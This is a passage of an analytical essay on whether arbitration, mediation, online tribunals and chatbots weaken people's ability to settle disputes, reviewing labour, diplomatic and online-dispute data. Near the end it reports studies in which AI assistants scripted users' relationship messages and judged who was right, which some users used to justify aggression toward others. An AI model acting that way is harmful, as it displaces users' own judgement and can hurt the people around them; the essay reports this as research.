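A pair that always needs help may depend on it, or the two sides may get on badly. Suppose half the pairs in a state are easy-going and reach impasse 20% of the time, while the other half are quarrelsome and reach it 80% of the time, and that these rates never change. Most of the pairs that reached impasse last time are quarrelsome, so 68% of the pairs in that group will reach it again, compared with 32% of the pairs that settled. Someone who saw only these two figures might conclude that using the procedure doubles the chance of needing it again, even though it has no effect.

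The order of a pair's impasses helps distinguish the two explanations. If 1 stands for an impasse and 0 for a settlement, 001 means two settlements followed by an impasse. When a pair's chance of impasse is always *p*, the orders 001, 010 and 100 are equally likely, each with probability *p*(1 − *p*)². This holds for any value of *p*, so the three orders should be about equally common in any mixture of easy-going and quarrelsome pairs.

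If a pair's first impasse permanently raises its chance of another from 30% to 50%, about 147 of 1,000 such pairs would follow the order 001, 105 would follow 010 and 75 would follow 100. An early impasse makes later ones more likely, so few pairs have one at the start and none afterwards. Among pairs with two impasses, 011 should be the most common order.

Butler and Ehrenberg (1981), in *Estimating the Narcotic Effect of Public Sector Impasse Procedures*, applied this test to the New York data. They found a narcotic effect in the early rounds, but it reversed in the later ones, where an impasse made another less likely. Kochan and Baderschneider replied in the same issue of the journal with *Choosing Techniques that Fit the Problem*, which repeated the test on the last three rounds with all the pairs in their original sample.

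| Order of the last three rounds | Pairs in Butler and Ehrenberg's count | Pairs in Kochan and Baderschneider's count |
|---|---|---|
| 001 | 13 | 17 |
| 010 | 13 | 11 |
| 100 | 14 | 11 |
| 011 | 7 | 10 |
| 101 | 11 | 19 |
| 110 | 23 | 11 |
| 000 | 25 | 20 |
| 111 | 16 | 37 |

In Butler and Ehrenberg's count, the three orders with one impasse are almost equally common, but 110 (impasse, impasse, no impasse) is more than three times as common as 011 (no impasse, impasse, impasse). If order made no difference, a split this uneven among the pairs with two impasses would occur about 0.6% of the time. The corresponding figure for Kochan and Baderschneider's count is about 16%, so their data show no clear effect in either direction.

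The two teams disagreed about which pairs to include. Butler and Ehrenberg left out pairs that had signed a three-year contract, for example, or had not negotiated at the beginning or end of the period. They also dropped five cases because the codebook they had received from Kochan and Baderschneider contained an error. But these exclusions cannot fully explain the gap, because the larger sample has only 11 pairs with the order 110, while the smaller one has 23. The teams must also have coded some of the same pairs differently. Because the reversal depends on choices like these, it is weak evidence that outside help makes people more self-reliant.

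The early narcotic effect is also less certain than it looks, because the order test cannot distinguish a habit from a general trend. If cities are running out of money and every pair's chance of impasse rises from 30% to 40% to 50% over three rounds, then 21% of pairs will follow the order 001, 14% will follow 010 and 9% will follow 100. A narcotic effect would produce the same pattern. Impasses were becoming more common across New York in those years, and Kochan and Baderschneider noticed that by the fourth and fifth rounds, pairs that had previously settled on their own were also using the procedures.

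The two sides disagreed partly about what "narcotic effect" means. Butler and Ehrenberg wanted to know whether going to impasse itself makes the next impasse more likely. Kochan and Baderschneider used the term for any repeated or heavy reliance, whatever its cause. They objected that the order test leaves out the pairs policymakers worry about most, because a pair that reaches impasse every time has no order to compare. They counted 37 such pairs out of 136.

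The narrow meaning is the right one for deciding whether AI mediation causes people to lose the ability to settle disputes. A town planning for an outage needs the broad meaning, because if Ruth and Daniel cannot settle anything without help, they will be stuck when the app stops working, whether or not the app is the reason they need help.

Evidence from other states suggests that any early effect fades. In *The Narcotic Effect of Impasse-Resolution Procedures*, Chelius and Extejt (1985) applied a refined version of the test to New York, Iowa, Indiana and Pennsylvania, and found that the positive effect of past use on further use disappeared after the first years of bargaining under a new law. Champlin, Bognanno and Schumann, in *Is arbitration habit forming?*, found that past use of arbitration in Minnesota between 1973 and 1980 made further use less likely. Butler and Ehrenberg guessed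 that bargainers either found the awards disappointing or got over the novelty. If people treat AI mediation the same way, a study of its first two or three years would exaggerate their long-run dependence.

### New York thirty years later

Decades later, Kochan and a larger team studied the state's police and firefighters again. *The Long-Haul Effects of Interest Arbitration* (Kochan, Lipsky and colleagues, 2009) compared the first three years of arbitration with 1995–2007.

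| | 1974–76 | 1995–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighters' negotiations reaching impasse | 57% | 28% |
| Police negotiations reaching impasse | 74% | 40% |
| Firefighters' contracts set by an arbitration award | 26% | 7% |
| Police contracts set by an arbitration award | 31% | 9% |

The first two rows matter most here because the two sides bring in outside help when they reach an impasse. Far more pairs were now reaching agreement by themselves. If having a third party available for thirty years had destroyed their ability to bargain, the numbers in those rows should have gone up.

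Mediators also seem to have done better with the impasses that remained. In the later period, 71% of firefighters' impasses and 78% of police impasses ended without an award. Kochan and colleagues call this a slight increase from 70% in the 1970s, but their other figures imply that the earlier rates were only about 54% and 58%. The 70% appears to be a share of all contracts, including those that never reached impasse, so the improvement was probably larger than they report.

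Kochan and colleagues tentatively suggest that the decline came about because having arbitration available may encourage both sides to be realistic and settle without an award. Experience may also have made arbitration less tempting. Both sides initially hoped for big victories, but they learned that panels hardly ever awarded one. Between 2001 and 2006, police raises averaged between 3.3% and 3.6% at the various steps of the salary scale, whether the two sides had negotiated them or a panel had imposed them, so there was little to gain from going to a panel.

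The design of the panels may have helped too. After the formal hearing, the neutral chair usually mediates in private between the two members the parties appointed, and these sessions sometimes end in a unanimous award. So even the pairs that went to arbitration kept negotiating, at least through their representatives. An AI system that issued a ruling from two written accounts would not give people this practice in negotiating.

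A less encouraging explanation for the decline is that arbitration became much slower. In 1976 an award came an average of 300 days after the old contract expired. By 2001–06 the wait was 790 days for police and 751 for firefighters. A panel cannot set terms for more than two years unless both sides consent, so most awards came out after the period they covered had ended. Some unions and employers may have settled to avoid the wait. But delay can appeal to a union, because the old terms stay in force in the meantime and its members later receive back pay in a lump sum.

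The main obstacle to applying the New York result to AI is that an AI mediator answers within seconds and costs almost nothing. If New York's unions and cities went back to settling their own disputes because the alternative was slow and seldom gave them an advantage, neighbours with a fast, nearly free app would have much less reason to do the same.

### What the New York record leaves out

The state agency in charge did not collect systematic data on impasses between 1976 and 1995, and a flood in the State Archives destroyed what it had. The surviving records therefore can't show whether dependence rose further in the 1980s before it fell.

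Kochan and colleagues also estimated how many contracts came up for negotiation each year. They assumed that there were about 97 firefighter and 326 police units and that a third of them negotiated each year. If they overestimated the number of negotiations, the true impasse rates would be higher than they report, but their estimate would have to be nearly double the true number to cancel the decline.

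A later count of awards is consistent with theirs. Empire Center's *Police and fire pay keep rising benefits sticky under arbitration*, a report critical of the law, reviewed 136 awards from 2003 to 2012. At 141 negotiations a year, that would be about one award for every ten negotiations. The comparison is rough because the two counts may not cover exactly the same employees. Empire Center's *Taylor Made* adds that the vast majority of public-sector negotiations in New York now end without a third party, though that includes teachers and other workers.

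The averages also hide some cities that have kept relying on outside help. Buffalo and its police and firefighters have gone to arbitration in nearly every contract negotiation since 1995, and Syracuse and Rochester have also used it heavily. All three already relied on outside help in the early years of the law. They may have become dependent then, but Kochan and colleagues point to a link with financial distress, which would make every contract hard to agree on.

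Most importantly, the state never took arbitration away. People knew that someone would decide for them if they failed to settle, so we can't tell from the settlement figures how they would have managed with nobody to turn to. The recent cuts to the US federal labour mediation service come closer to a real withdrawal of outside help.

### Places where the dependence lasted

The narcotic effect seems to have persisted in Canada. *Interest arbitration and the narcotic effect* (Campolieti and Riddell, 2019) studied contracts for police, firefighters and hospital workers in Ontario from 1981 to 2012. In all three groups, having used arbitration made a union and employer more likely to use it again, although the groups differed greatly in how often they used it.

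This does not contradict the decline in New York, because the Ontario study followed individual pairs, whereas the 2009 New York study compared averages. Suppose that pairs go to arbitration 10% of the time after a settlement and 20% of the time after an award. Each award then doubles the chance of another, which is a strong narcotic effect, yet over the years only about 11% of negotiations will end in an award. Arbitration can therefore be habit-forming without the habit spreading through the whole community, as long as most people rarely go to arbitration after a settlement.

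The Ontario method accounts for lasting differences between pairs, such as two sides that have always disliked each other. Temporary differences are harder to rule out. A city that is broke for ten years may go to arbitration three times in a row and then stop, which would look as if it had formed a habit of using arbitration and then lost it.

Currie (1989), in *Who Uses Interest Arbitration?*, examined 35 years of bargaining by teachers in British Columbia and found that those who had used arbitration in the previous round were at least 10% more likely than others to use it in the current one. *Is Arbitration Addictive?* (1993) found only weak evidence of dependence on arbitration among these teachers, and none in a laboratory experiment. It concluded that merely using arbitration does not create dependence by making arbitrators more predictable or by changing what bargainers think of each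 other.

Adding a mediation stage doesn't necessarily reduce the use of arbitration. *Does Mediation-Arbitration Reduce Arbitration Rates?* (Campolieti and Riddell, 2020) compared Ontario's firefighters with its police after a procedure combining mediation and arbitration was introduced. The firefighters' use of arbitration rose relative to that of the police.

These records make a severe and universal loss of bargaining ability unlikely, but they don't rule out a smaller effect on the people who use third parties most. The records are also about professional negotiators, who have lawyers, budgets and a fixed date for the next round. Ruth has none of these, and she may not have another serious quarrel with a neighbour for years.

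### Bargainers who learn more slowly

The tests so far assume that, without a third party, a pair's chance of settling would stay the same from one round to the next. Bolton and Katok (1998), in *Reinterpreting Arbitration's Narcotic Effect*, argue instead that people who bargain repeatedly get better at it, because they learn how the other side behaves and develop shared conventions. They cite an earlier study of American manufacturing, which found that more experienced bargaining pairs had fewer strikes. A falling impasse rate under arbitration could therefore hide a narcotic effect if the rate would have fallen faster without arbitration.

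To test this, they paired students anonymously and had each pair divide 100 chips, worth 24 cents each, in 12 rounds. Each student proposed a division, saw the other's proposal, and then either accepted it or insisted on their own. When both insisted, 25 of the pairs got nothing, while in the other 25 an arbitrator gave the two students equal awards, which averaged 45 chips each and never exceeded 50. An equal split was therefore always at least as good as going to the arbitrator.

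Pairs without an arbitrator failed to agree in 18% of the first six rounds and 7% of the last six. Pairs with an arbitrator failed in 37% of the first six and 22% of the last six. Both groups learned, but the failure rate fell by 63% without an arbitrator and only 40% with one. Almost all of the learning came from failures, after which people moderated their demands. Each past failure reduced a pair's chance of failing again by about 16 percentage points without an arbitrator and by 10 points with one.

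This finding is somewhat less certain than it sounds. The gap between 16 and 10 points was not statistically significant in the simplest of three models (p = .118), though it was in the other two. The pairs with an arbitrator improved more when improvement was measured in percentage points instead of proportions, because they had more room to improve.

If Bolton and Katok are right, people with a safety net learn to bargain more slowly because failure has milder consequences for them. The danger is then closer to never-skilling than to deskilling, since they don't forget what they already know. Ruth's grandson may need a few quarrels to end badly before he learns to settle them, and an AI mediator that resolved every one would keep him from learning how.

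Another 106 pairs bargained alone for six rounds before an arbitrator was introduced. They then failed to agree more often in all four versions of the experiment. In the version most like the original, the failure rate rose from 20% to 40%, about the same as for pairs who had an arbitrator from the start. Experience of settling alone did not stop people from relying on the arbitrator once one was available. Bolton and Katok did not test the reverse order, in which pairs start with an arbitrator and then lose it, as a community would if it lost its AI mediator.

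More recent laboratory work has found a narcotic effect, in which parties who go to arbitration become more likely to go again. Dickinson, McEvoy and Bruner, in *The impact of sleep restriction on interpersonal conflict resolution*, controlled how much people slept for a week before they bargained. The effect was stronger in sleepier pairs.

Bolton and Katok also describe what happened when bargainers lost a shared method for settling. In 1971, British Columbia's teachers and school boards agreed to set raises by a formula based on private-sector pay, and about 3% of their negotiations ended in dispute. The boards thought the results were too generous and refused to use the formula again. In 1972, over 60% of negotiations ended in dispute.

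One year is too short for anyone to forget how to bargain. The boards had also rejected the formula because they disliked its results, so some bitterness was likely anyway. But the case shows how quickly agreement can collapse when people lose their guide to what a reasonable settlement looks like. A town might come to rely on an AI mediator for the same guidance. If the mediator were no longer available, residents would have to work out again what counts as fair, even if they could all still bargain well.

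### Mediation between states

The longest record of human mediation, as opposed to arbitration, comes from international crises. In *Agreement without peace?*, Beardsley (2008) analysed crises from 1918 to 2001 and argued that mediation at first helps the two sides find terms that both will accept. But as the mediator's influence fades and their demands change, the agreement may prove less durable than one they would have reached alone.

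The effects of mediation depend on how the mediator behaves. *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes* (Beardsley, Biswas and colleagues, 2006) compares three styles: facilitation; formulation, which is close to evaluative mediation; and manipulation, in which the mediator also uses rewards and threats. Manipulation was the most effective at producing a formal agreement, but facilitation did the most to reduce tension after the crisis.

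Ruhe and Volg (2021), in *Sticks and carrots for peace*, reanalysed the evidence and reached a different conclusion. Crises that ended with manipulative mediation were followed by more stability than crises with no mediation. This advantage weakened over time and was no longer statistically significant after several years, but it did not turn into a disadvantage. Gentler mediation made no apparent difference to stability.

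Much of the disagreement is about how to measure whether peace lasts. One measure is the hazard rate, the chance that a peace that has held so far will break down this year. Another is the survival rate, the share of all settlements that are still holding. Suppose that 2% of surviving mediated settlements fail in each of the first three years and 10% in each year after that, while 6% of surviving unmediated settlements fail every year. From the fourth year onwards, a mediated peace is more likely to break down than an unmediated one. Yet after five years 76% of the mediated settlements still hold, compared with 73% of the others, and the two groups draw level only in the sixth year. It would therefore be correct to conclude from the hazard rates that mediated settlements become more fragile than unmediated ones, and from the survival rates that mediation keeps more settlements intact for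 several years.

In his reply, *Clarifying the mediation dilemma*, Beardsley accepts that survival rates make the trade-off clearer for policymakers and that gentler mediation does less for stability than he had thought. But he maintains that changing hazard rates are the right test of his theory, that Ruhe and Volg misstated some of his claims, and that almost all of his original findings stand.

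Neither analysis can fully establish whether mediation causes the later breakdowns. Beardsley's dissertation, *Politics by means other than war*, points out that governments decide whether to accept a mediator partly by how they expect the conflict to turn out. If they accept mediators mainly in conflicts they cannot end themselves, mediated settlements will be fragile whatever the mediator does. Dominic Rohner's review of research on mediation and peace agreements also concludes that a causal effect has been difficult to establish.

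### A bad agreement or a lost skill

Even if Beardsley is right, his theory is about weak agreements and does not require the two governments to have become worse at negotiating. Suppose the company behind Ruth and Daniel's app pays Daniel £20 a month in vouchers to keep the dog indoors. When the vouchers stop, he lets the dog out again. The agreement fails because it depended on the vouchers, though both neighbours may be as good at settling quarrels as before.

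Researchers can tell a bad agreement from a lack of skill by giving the same people a new dispute. If they handle it as well as similar people who never had a mediator, their skills are intact and the earlier agreement was bad. If they do worse, they have lost skills or never learned them. Research on whether a peace lasts cannot separate these explanations, because it follows only the old dispute.

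The distinction affects what a town should do, because practice would not save an agreement that depends on vouchers, and better terms would not help a man who cannot face his neighbour. It also matters whether the mediator ever leaves. Beardsley's *The mediation dilemma* examines Henry Kissinger's and Jimmy Carter's diplomacy, among other cases. The peace Carter brokered between Egypt and Israel has lasted more than four decades, but the United States has given aid to both countries throughout.

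AI mediators have no aid budget or army, so most of them would count as facilitators or formulators. The international record gives little reason to expect that kind of mediation to make relapses more or less common. The exception would be a service that also keeps agreements going, for example by reminding Daniel every evening to bring the dog in or by holding a deposit. If that service failed, old quarrels would reopen at the same time as people lost its help with new ones.

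### Outside enforcement and norms

A service that held deposits would be an enforcer, and economists and psychologists have tested how outside enforcement affects people's willingness to treat each other well. Ellickson's ranchers kept their norms even though they could always have gone to court, but the experiments suggest that the strength of enforcement matters.

In *More Order with Less Law* (2001), Iris Bohnet, Bruno Frey and Steffen Huck used a model and a laboratory experiment to study how outside enforcement affects trustworthiness. One person decides whether to enter a deal without knowing whether the other will keep it. If the other person cheats, an enforcer might step in. People kept their promises when enforcement was strong. They also became more trustworthy when it was weak, but less trustworthy when it was in between.

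Suppose, for example, that 40% of people are honest, and that a deal gains you 10 if the other side honours it and loses you 10 if not. If the enforcer puts things right one time in ten, a deal with someone chosen at random goes well 46% of the time, so you would deal only with people you had reason to trust. People then have a reason to be honest, because nobody will deal with a known cheat. If the enforcer succeeds half the time, the deal goes well 70% of the time, so you would deal with people without checking whether they were honest, and cheats would get deals too. By this logic, a service that fixed about half of all broken promises could do more harm to a community's norms than one that hardly fixed any.

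Juan-Camilo Cardenas, John Stranlund and Cleve Willis studied a similar question in Colombian villages in *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out* (2000). Villagers played a game in which each decided how much time to spend gathering firewood from a shared forest, knowing that heavy gathering would spoil the local water. Without outside rules, they gathered less than pure self-interest would predict. Some groups then got an outside rule limiting how much each person could take, with a small chance of inspection and a fine. People in these groups began to behave more selfishly, and the groups were no better off, contrary to what standard economic theory predicted. Groups whose members could talk to each other, instead of having the rule, did better.

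The rule seems to have shifted villagers' attention from what they owed each other to whether they would get caught. But the rule was weak, so the result is little evidence about the effects of strict enforcement. A good mediator also gets people to talk, so the experiment is stronger evidence against outside rules than against outside help.

These two studies measured behaviour while the enforcer was present. *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), a field experiment by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, also measured it after a penalty was removed. They observed ten day-care centres in Israel for 20 weeks. After four weeks, six of the centres began to fine parents who collected their children late, and lateness gradually rose to roughly twice its earlier level. The centres dropped the fine at the start of the seventeenth week, but parents went on coming late just as often. Parents may have felt bad about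 keeping a teacher waiting before the fine was introduced, but after it was dropped they seem to have thought of the extra time as a free service.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that a norm failed to return after an outside system was removed. The researchers followed the parents for only a few weeks after the fine ended, so the old norm may have recovered later. Unlike a mediator, a fine also puts a price on bad behaviour.

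It may also matter whether the outside help is binding. In *The Effects of Contracts on Interpersonal Trust* (2002), Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan had people play trust games with binding contracts, non-binding contracts or none. People who cooperated under a binding contract tended to credit the contract for their partner's good behaviour, and trust fell when the contract was removed. A non-binding contract let them credit the partner instead. Mediation produces agreements the parties choose, so it should damage trust less than arbitration does. But if Ruth believes Daniel is only being reasonable because the AI wrote his messages, she may not credit him.

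Effective outside enforcement may, however, make people more generous. In *From Good Institutions to Generous Citizens* (2017), Michael Stagnaro, Antonio Arechar and David Rand surveyed 707 Americans and found that those who said they lived under better institutions gave more money to a stranger. The researchers then had 516 people play a group game in which a central authority punished those who contributed too little. The authority was effective for some players and ineffective for others. Those who had played under the effective authority were afterwards more generous to a stranger, although nobody was now making them share. Good enforcement had apparently got them used to cooperating.

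It did not make them significantly more or less willing to pay to punish someone else's selfishness. The ranchers relied on that willingness when they complained and gossiped about a bad neighbour. Neighbours who had used a good AI system might therefore stay friendly after losing it, but there might be nobody willing to tell Daniel that he had broken his word. However, the experiment lasted only one session, and leaving such confrontations to software for years could have a larger effect.

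## Records from online dispute resolution and chatbot use

By the early 2010s, eBay's software was handling about 60 million disputes a year, and about 90% of them closed without help from eBay's staff, according to *The New Handshake* (2017), by the law professor Amy Schmitz and Colin Rule, who ran eBay's dispute system until 2011. Software has therefore been settling disputes on a large scale for well over a decade. If this had weakened people's ability to settle disputes themselves, the records might show some sign of it.

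### How eBay's system works

Suppose Ruth gives up on Daniel and buys a second-hand white-noise machine on eBay, which arrives broken.

1. She picks her problem from a short list, such as an item that never came or one that differs from its description, and states what she wants.
2. The software tells her what usually happens in such cases and offers the seller some remedies, such as a full refund, a partial refund or a replacement.
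3. If they can't agree on one of these, they can write to each other through the site.
4. If they still disagree after a few days, she can ask eBay to decide, and eBay can make the seller pay.

The software handles most of the first two steps. Ruth doesn't have to word her complaint or guess what would be reasonable to ask for, and the seller can refund her without writing anything. The 90% therefore includes refunds made without discussion and complaints buyers abandoned, as well as cases the two sides talked through.

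Ruth probably loses little practice at settling disputes. Without the system, she would have sent a message or two to a stranger hundreds of miles away and then written off her £25. A busy seller may lose more, since soothing angry customers used to be part of the job.

### A tribunal that neighbours use

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which opened in 2016 as Canada's first online tribunal, is a better source because it publishes how its cases end and some of the people who use it live in the same building. It handles small claims up to C$5,000, some disputes about car accidents, and condominium ("strata") disputes.

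Most claims at the Civil Resolution Tribunal can go through four stages. First, a person answers questions in the Solution Explorer, a free online tool that explains the law and supplies template letters. If the person files a claim and the other side responds, they can negotiate on a private platform. If that fails, a case manager tries to help them agree and, according to the tribunal's *What is facilitation?*, may give a non-binding opinion on the issues. Finally, a tribunal member can make a decision that the courts will enforce.

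People still do most of the mediating and deciding. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *2024/2025 Annual Report* lists 112 employees and full-time members and a cost of about C$2,100 per dispute. Fees covered about 4% of the tribunal's expenses.

In the year to March 2025, people used the Solution Explorer 35,146 times and filed 8,806 claims, about one for every four uses. The tribunal takes this as a sign that many people who didn't file resolved their disputes independently. Some surely did, but how many is unclear because the tool is anonymous, one person can use it several times, and someone who learns that the law is against her may drop the matter.

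An early account by The Legal Education Foundation made a similar leap, inferring from the roughly 15% of small claims that reached the decision stage that as many as 85% were resolved by negotiation or mediation. A claim can also end because the other side never replies, and the tribunal then normally assumes that party is liable. In 2018/19, 39% of small claims ended in such a default or in a ruling against someone who had broken the tribunal's rules.

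The annual report's tables make it possible to follow small claims over time.

| How small claims ended | Up to March 2022 | 2022/23 | 2023/24 | 2024/25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed or withdrawn | 37% | 44% | 45% | 47% |
| Default or non-compliance | 33% | 23% | 25% | 22% |
| Final decision | 19% | 24% | 22% | 23% |
| Refused or other | 10% | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Agreed or withdrawn, as a share of these and final decisions | 66% | 64% | 68% | 67% |

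The tribunal reports that the share of all claims that were agreed or withdrawn grew from 33% in 2018/19 to 54% in 2024/25. Part of the rise comes from motor injury claims, 91% of which now end this way, so the full increase can't be taken as a sign that people got better at settling. Without motor injury claims, the 2024/25 figure would be 48%.

Most of the rise in small claims seems to come from the fall in defaults. The last row of the table, which excludes defaults, has hardly changed. More people now answer a claim against them, which is a gain, but those who take part seem to avoid a decision about as often as before. The row only roughly represents those who take part, because some people withdraw before the other side has replied. On this evidence, several years of access to the tribunal made people neither better nor worse at settling small claims.

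The strata figures are more encouraging, and they matter more here because the parties have to go on living near each other. The same measure rose from 51% in the years up to March 2022 to 61% in 2024/25. However, the jump came in 2023/24, when the average wait for all types of dispute rose from 150 to 208 days, and the wait reached 277 days the year after. HiiL's *Case study on British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal* (2022) gave a median of 57 days for small claims; by 2024/25 it was 198. Some of the people who withdrew may have settled, and others may have got tired of waiting.

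Two monthly reports from the Civil Resolution Tribunal show how hard it is to tell whether people who withdraw a dispute have settled it or given up. The *CRT Statistics Snapshot* (2018) reports that the tribunal completed 701 disputes in November 2018, of which 111 ended by agreement during facilitation and 87 were withdrawn. In one month of 2026, the tribunal again closed 701 small claims, strata and society disputes, but recorded 31 agreements and 305 withdrawals. Perhaps more people now withdraw once they have agreed, as the tribunal says many do, or perhaps more of them give up. The best measure of unaided skill would be the number of pairs who settle on the negotiation platform before a case manager steps in, but the annual tables don't separate those pairs from the rest.

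Despite longer waits, new strata claims rose by 13% and new small claims by 37% between 2021/22 and 2024/25. The number of claims shows no sign that delays pushed people back to settling disputes by themselves, as slow arbitration may have done with unions and cities in New York.

The tribunal may also be better for a community's norms than a private app, because it publishes most of its final decisions and anyone can search them. The owners of one condominium wanted to keep an inflatable hot tub on their rooftop balcony, where the building's rules allowed patio furniture. The tribunal decided in 2022 that the hot tub counted as patio furniture, and the province's Court of Appeal decided in 2024 that it did not. Anyone in a building with a similar rule can now look up how it was interpreted. But they learn this from judges, whereas Ostrom's irrigators worked out the meaning of their rules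 in front of each other.

Some disputes also shouldn't be used to give the parties more practice at negotiating. For example, when someone shares an intimate image without consent, the tribunal skips negotiation and helps the victim get an order quickly.

### A service that governments switched off

In 2016 the European Union opened an online platform for complaints about internet purchases. It later shut down everywhere at once, which is rare for a dispute service. While it operated, the platform passed each complaint to the trader. If the two sides agreed on an approved dispute body within 30 days, that body took the case. Otherwise the platform closed the complaint automatically.

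Traders mostly ignored complaints sent through the EU's online dispute resolution platform. According to Regulation 2024/3228, which abolished the platform, only about 2% of complaints got a positive reply from the trader, or about 200 cases a year across the Union. The platform stopped accepting complaints in March 2025 and closed on 20 July, seven months after the EU adopted the law. Consumers could still write to the trader, go to a national dispute body, ask a European Consumer Centre for free advice on a cross-border purchase, or use a simplified court procedure for claims up to €5,000.

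This is almost no evidence about dependence, because with about one case a year for every two million Europeans, hardly anyone could have come to rely on the platform. It does show how little a neutral service can do when the other side has no reason to take part, which is the problem Ruth would face if Daniel deleted the app. It also shows that a public service can disappear within months because it isn't worth the money.

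### Courts, arbitrators and separated parents

Courts have mostly used ODR to replace trips to the courthouse. J.J. Prescott's *Improving Access to Justice in State Courts with Platform Technology* (2017) studied Michigan courts that let people handle minor cases, such as traffic matters, online. Cases finished sooner and fewer people defaulted. But traffic cases are disputes with the state, and going to court in person taught few people how to settle a dispute with a neighbour.

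Utah's pilot for small claims, which began in 2018, is closer to mediation, because the two sides type messages to each other and a trained facilitator can join in. Researchers at the University of Arizona tested the platform in 2020 and found that people had trouble with basic steps such as registering and understanding what to do next. Chaire LexUM's *Survey finds British Columbia’s Civil Resolution Tribunal improves access to justice* reports similar gaps, with calls for guides to help users through the process and for more freedom to bring a representative. Some people still need to be good at arguing their own case when they use this software.

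AI arbitration has so far taken over even less of ordinary people's practice at settling disputes. The American Arbitration Association launched its AI Arbitrator for construction disputes in November 2025, but the parties to these disputes are usually businesses, and the AI does work that a human arbitrator would otherwise do. In *AI and Online Dispute Resolution*, Rule (2026) writes that today's dispute software mainly does clerical jobs, such as intake, scheduling and payments, and assists with negotiation. He lists coaching, reframing and automated negotiation as future uses. Chatbots can already do a fair amount of all three, so people may be handing these parts of a dispute to them before any official service takes them on.

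Separated parents are the group most like Ruth and Daniel, since they have to deal with each other for years. Some use apps such as OurFamilyWizard, and family courts sometimes order them to. OurFamilyWizard's ToneMeter feature flags words in a draft message that may come across as hostile, and newer versions can also suggest different wording.

Flagging hostile wording may do more for parents' skills than rewording it for them. A parent who sees that "as usual" sounds like an insult has to find another way to put it and may remember next time, while a parent who is given a replacement sentence only has to accept it. The company could check whether either feature teaches parents anything by comparing their first drafts over time. If parents were learning, the software would flag fewer words in their tenth month than in their first. If they were coming to rely on it, their first drafts would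 stay as hostile or get worse, while the messages they sent remained polite.

### How often people take quarrels to a chatbot

All these services record each case someone opens, but Ruth leaves no such record when she asks a chatbot what to say to Daniel. At the start of December 2026, several outlets, including Sky TG24 in *Se il chatbot diventa il nostro personal guru* (2026), reported that users seek life advice in 15% of ChatGPT conversations, and that nearly half of those conversations concern relationships. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) traces the figure to Kashmir Hill's New York Times article of 29 November, "A.I. Is His Wingman". Hill took it from an internal document that an OpenAI employee had shared with the newspaper. OpenAI has not published the figure.

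About 7% of ChatGPT conversations concern relationships, if one estimate is right. But OpenAI's large September 2025 study, *How people are using ChatGPT*, led to headlines about how rare such use was. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* reports the study's figure for relationships and personal reflection as 1.9% of messages.

The 7% is a share of conversations and the 1.9% is a share of messages, but this probably doesn't explain the gap. The conversations in the 7% would have to be about a quarter as long as the others, and people rarely describe a quarrel briefly. Use may have grown between the two counts. The counts may also have sorted conversations differently, since the 2025 study had a separate category for help with personal writing, which might have included a request to draft a note to Daniel.

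The method of sorting conversations can greatly change how common a topic appears. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that American adults had agreed to share. Health was the main subject of 10% of them, but the share about health rose to 22% when a classifier was applied to every conversation and emotional support was included. A conversation about feeling miserable over a feud with a sister could be counted under health, relationships or neither.

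The figure for Claude is far lower. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026, each with a different user. About 6% asked for personal guidance, and 12% of those were about relationships, so about 0.7% of all conversations asked for guidance about relationships. Anthropic counted only people who asked what they should do themselves. Claude's users also spend much more of their time on software than most people do.

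Even a low estimate of 1.9% of 2.5 billion daily messages is almost 50 million messages a day to ChatGPT alone. Many of these have nothing to do with a dispute, since asking how to talk to a crush also counts as relationship advice. But if even one in a hundred concerned a quarrel, people would send about 170 million such messages a year, which would make chatbots a plausible rival to any formal dispute service.

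These totals don't measure how much talking with other people the chatbot replaced. In Anthropic's sample, 22% of people mentioned they had also sought support elsewhere, such as from friends, family or professionals. Others may have done so without mentioning it. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't tell from transcripts whom people would have asked instead. If Ruth would otherwise have asked her sister, her sister too loses some practice at hearing out an angry person and tactfully telling her she is partly to blame.

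Some people use a chatbot in a way that keeps them talking to each other. Faisal mentions a couple in their forties who bring in ChatGPT as a mediator when their arguments get heated, because it slows the conversation down. This is AI mediation in the full sense, and both partners are still present. But in the material Hill obtained, OpenAI staff warned that ChatGPT, when giving relationship advice, could escalate a user's emotions and start analysing before it had enough information.

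In 2025 Common Sense Media, an American charity, surveyed 1,060 teenagers about AI companions, meaning chatbots that people talk to as they would to a friend. About 72% had tried one, and roughly a third of the users had discussed something serious with it instead of with a person. 39% of users said they had applied in real life social skills they had practised with the AI. This is weak evidence of learning, because most people are poor judges of their own social skills, but it does suggest that some of them use the chatbot to rehearse. A Resume Builder poll the same year found that about six in ten American managers used AI in decisions about their staff, such as raises and dismissals. These decisions can easily lead to disputes, but they are not disputes themselves.

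### Messages that people wished they had not sent

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on people who let AI speak for them. The study used AI models to screen and classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for cases where the AI might lead people to believe false things, adopt judgements that weren't their own or act against their values. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of at least one of these, compared with under 1% for software development.

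When people handed over decisions or actions that depended on their values, the AI most often wrote a complete script, and the most common subject was personal relationships. In one group of conversations, users asked what to say to a romantic interest, sent the AI's reply nearly word for word and came back for the next one. Some of these conversations ran to more than 100 exchanges, and the AI even told users how many hours to wait before answering. In another group, people asked the AI who was in the right and used its verdicts to justify increasingly aggressive behaviour towards neighbours, relatives and others.

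Sharma and colleagues describe about 50 cases in which users sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached to partners, relatives or exes, and then came back upset. They regretted sending words that did not feel like their own, or not trusting their own intuition. Overall, signs that someone had acted against their values appeared in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers could only count people who returned to the same conversation to complain.

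These cases are not evidence of deskilling. Sharma and colleagues state that they measured what happened to people, not changes in what people were able to do. A woman who reads the message she sent and thinks "that isn't me" can still tell a good message from a bad one. Users who felt no regret might be a greater worry, but they include everyone for whom the AI's wording worked well.

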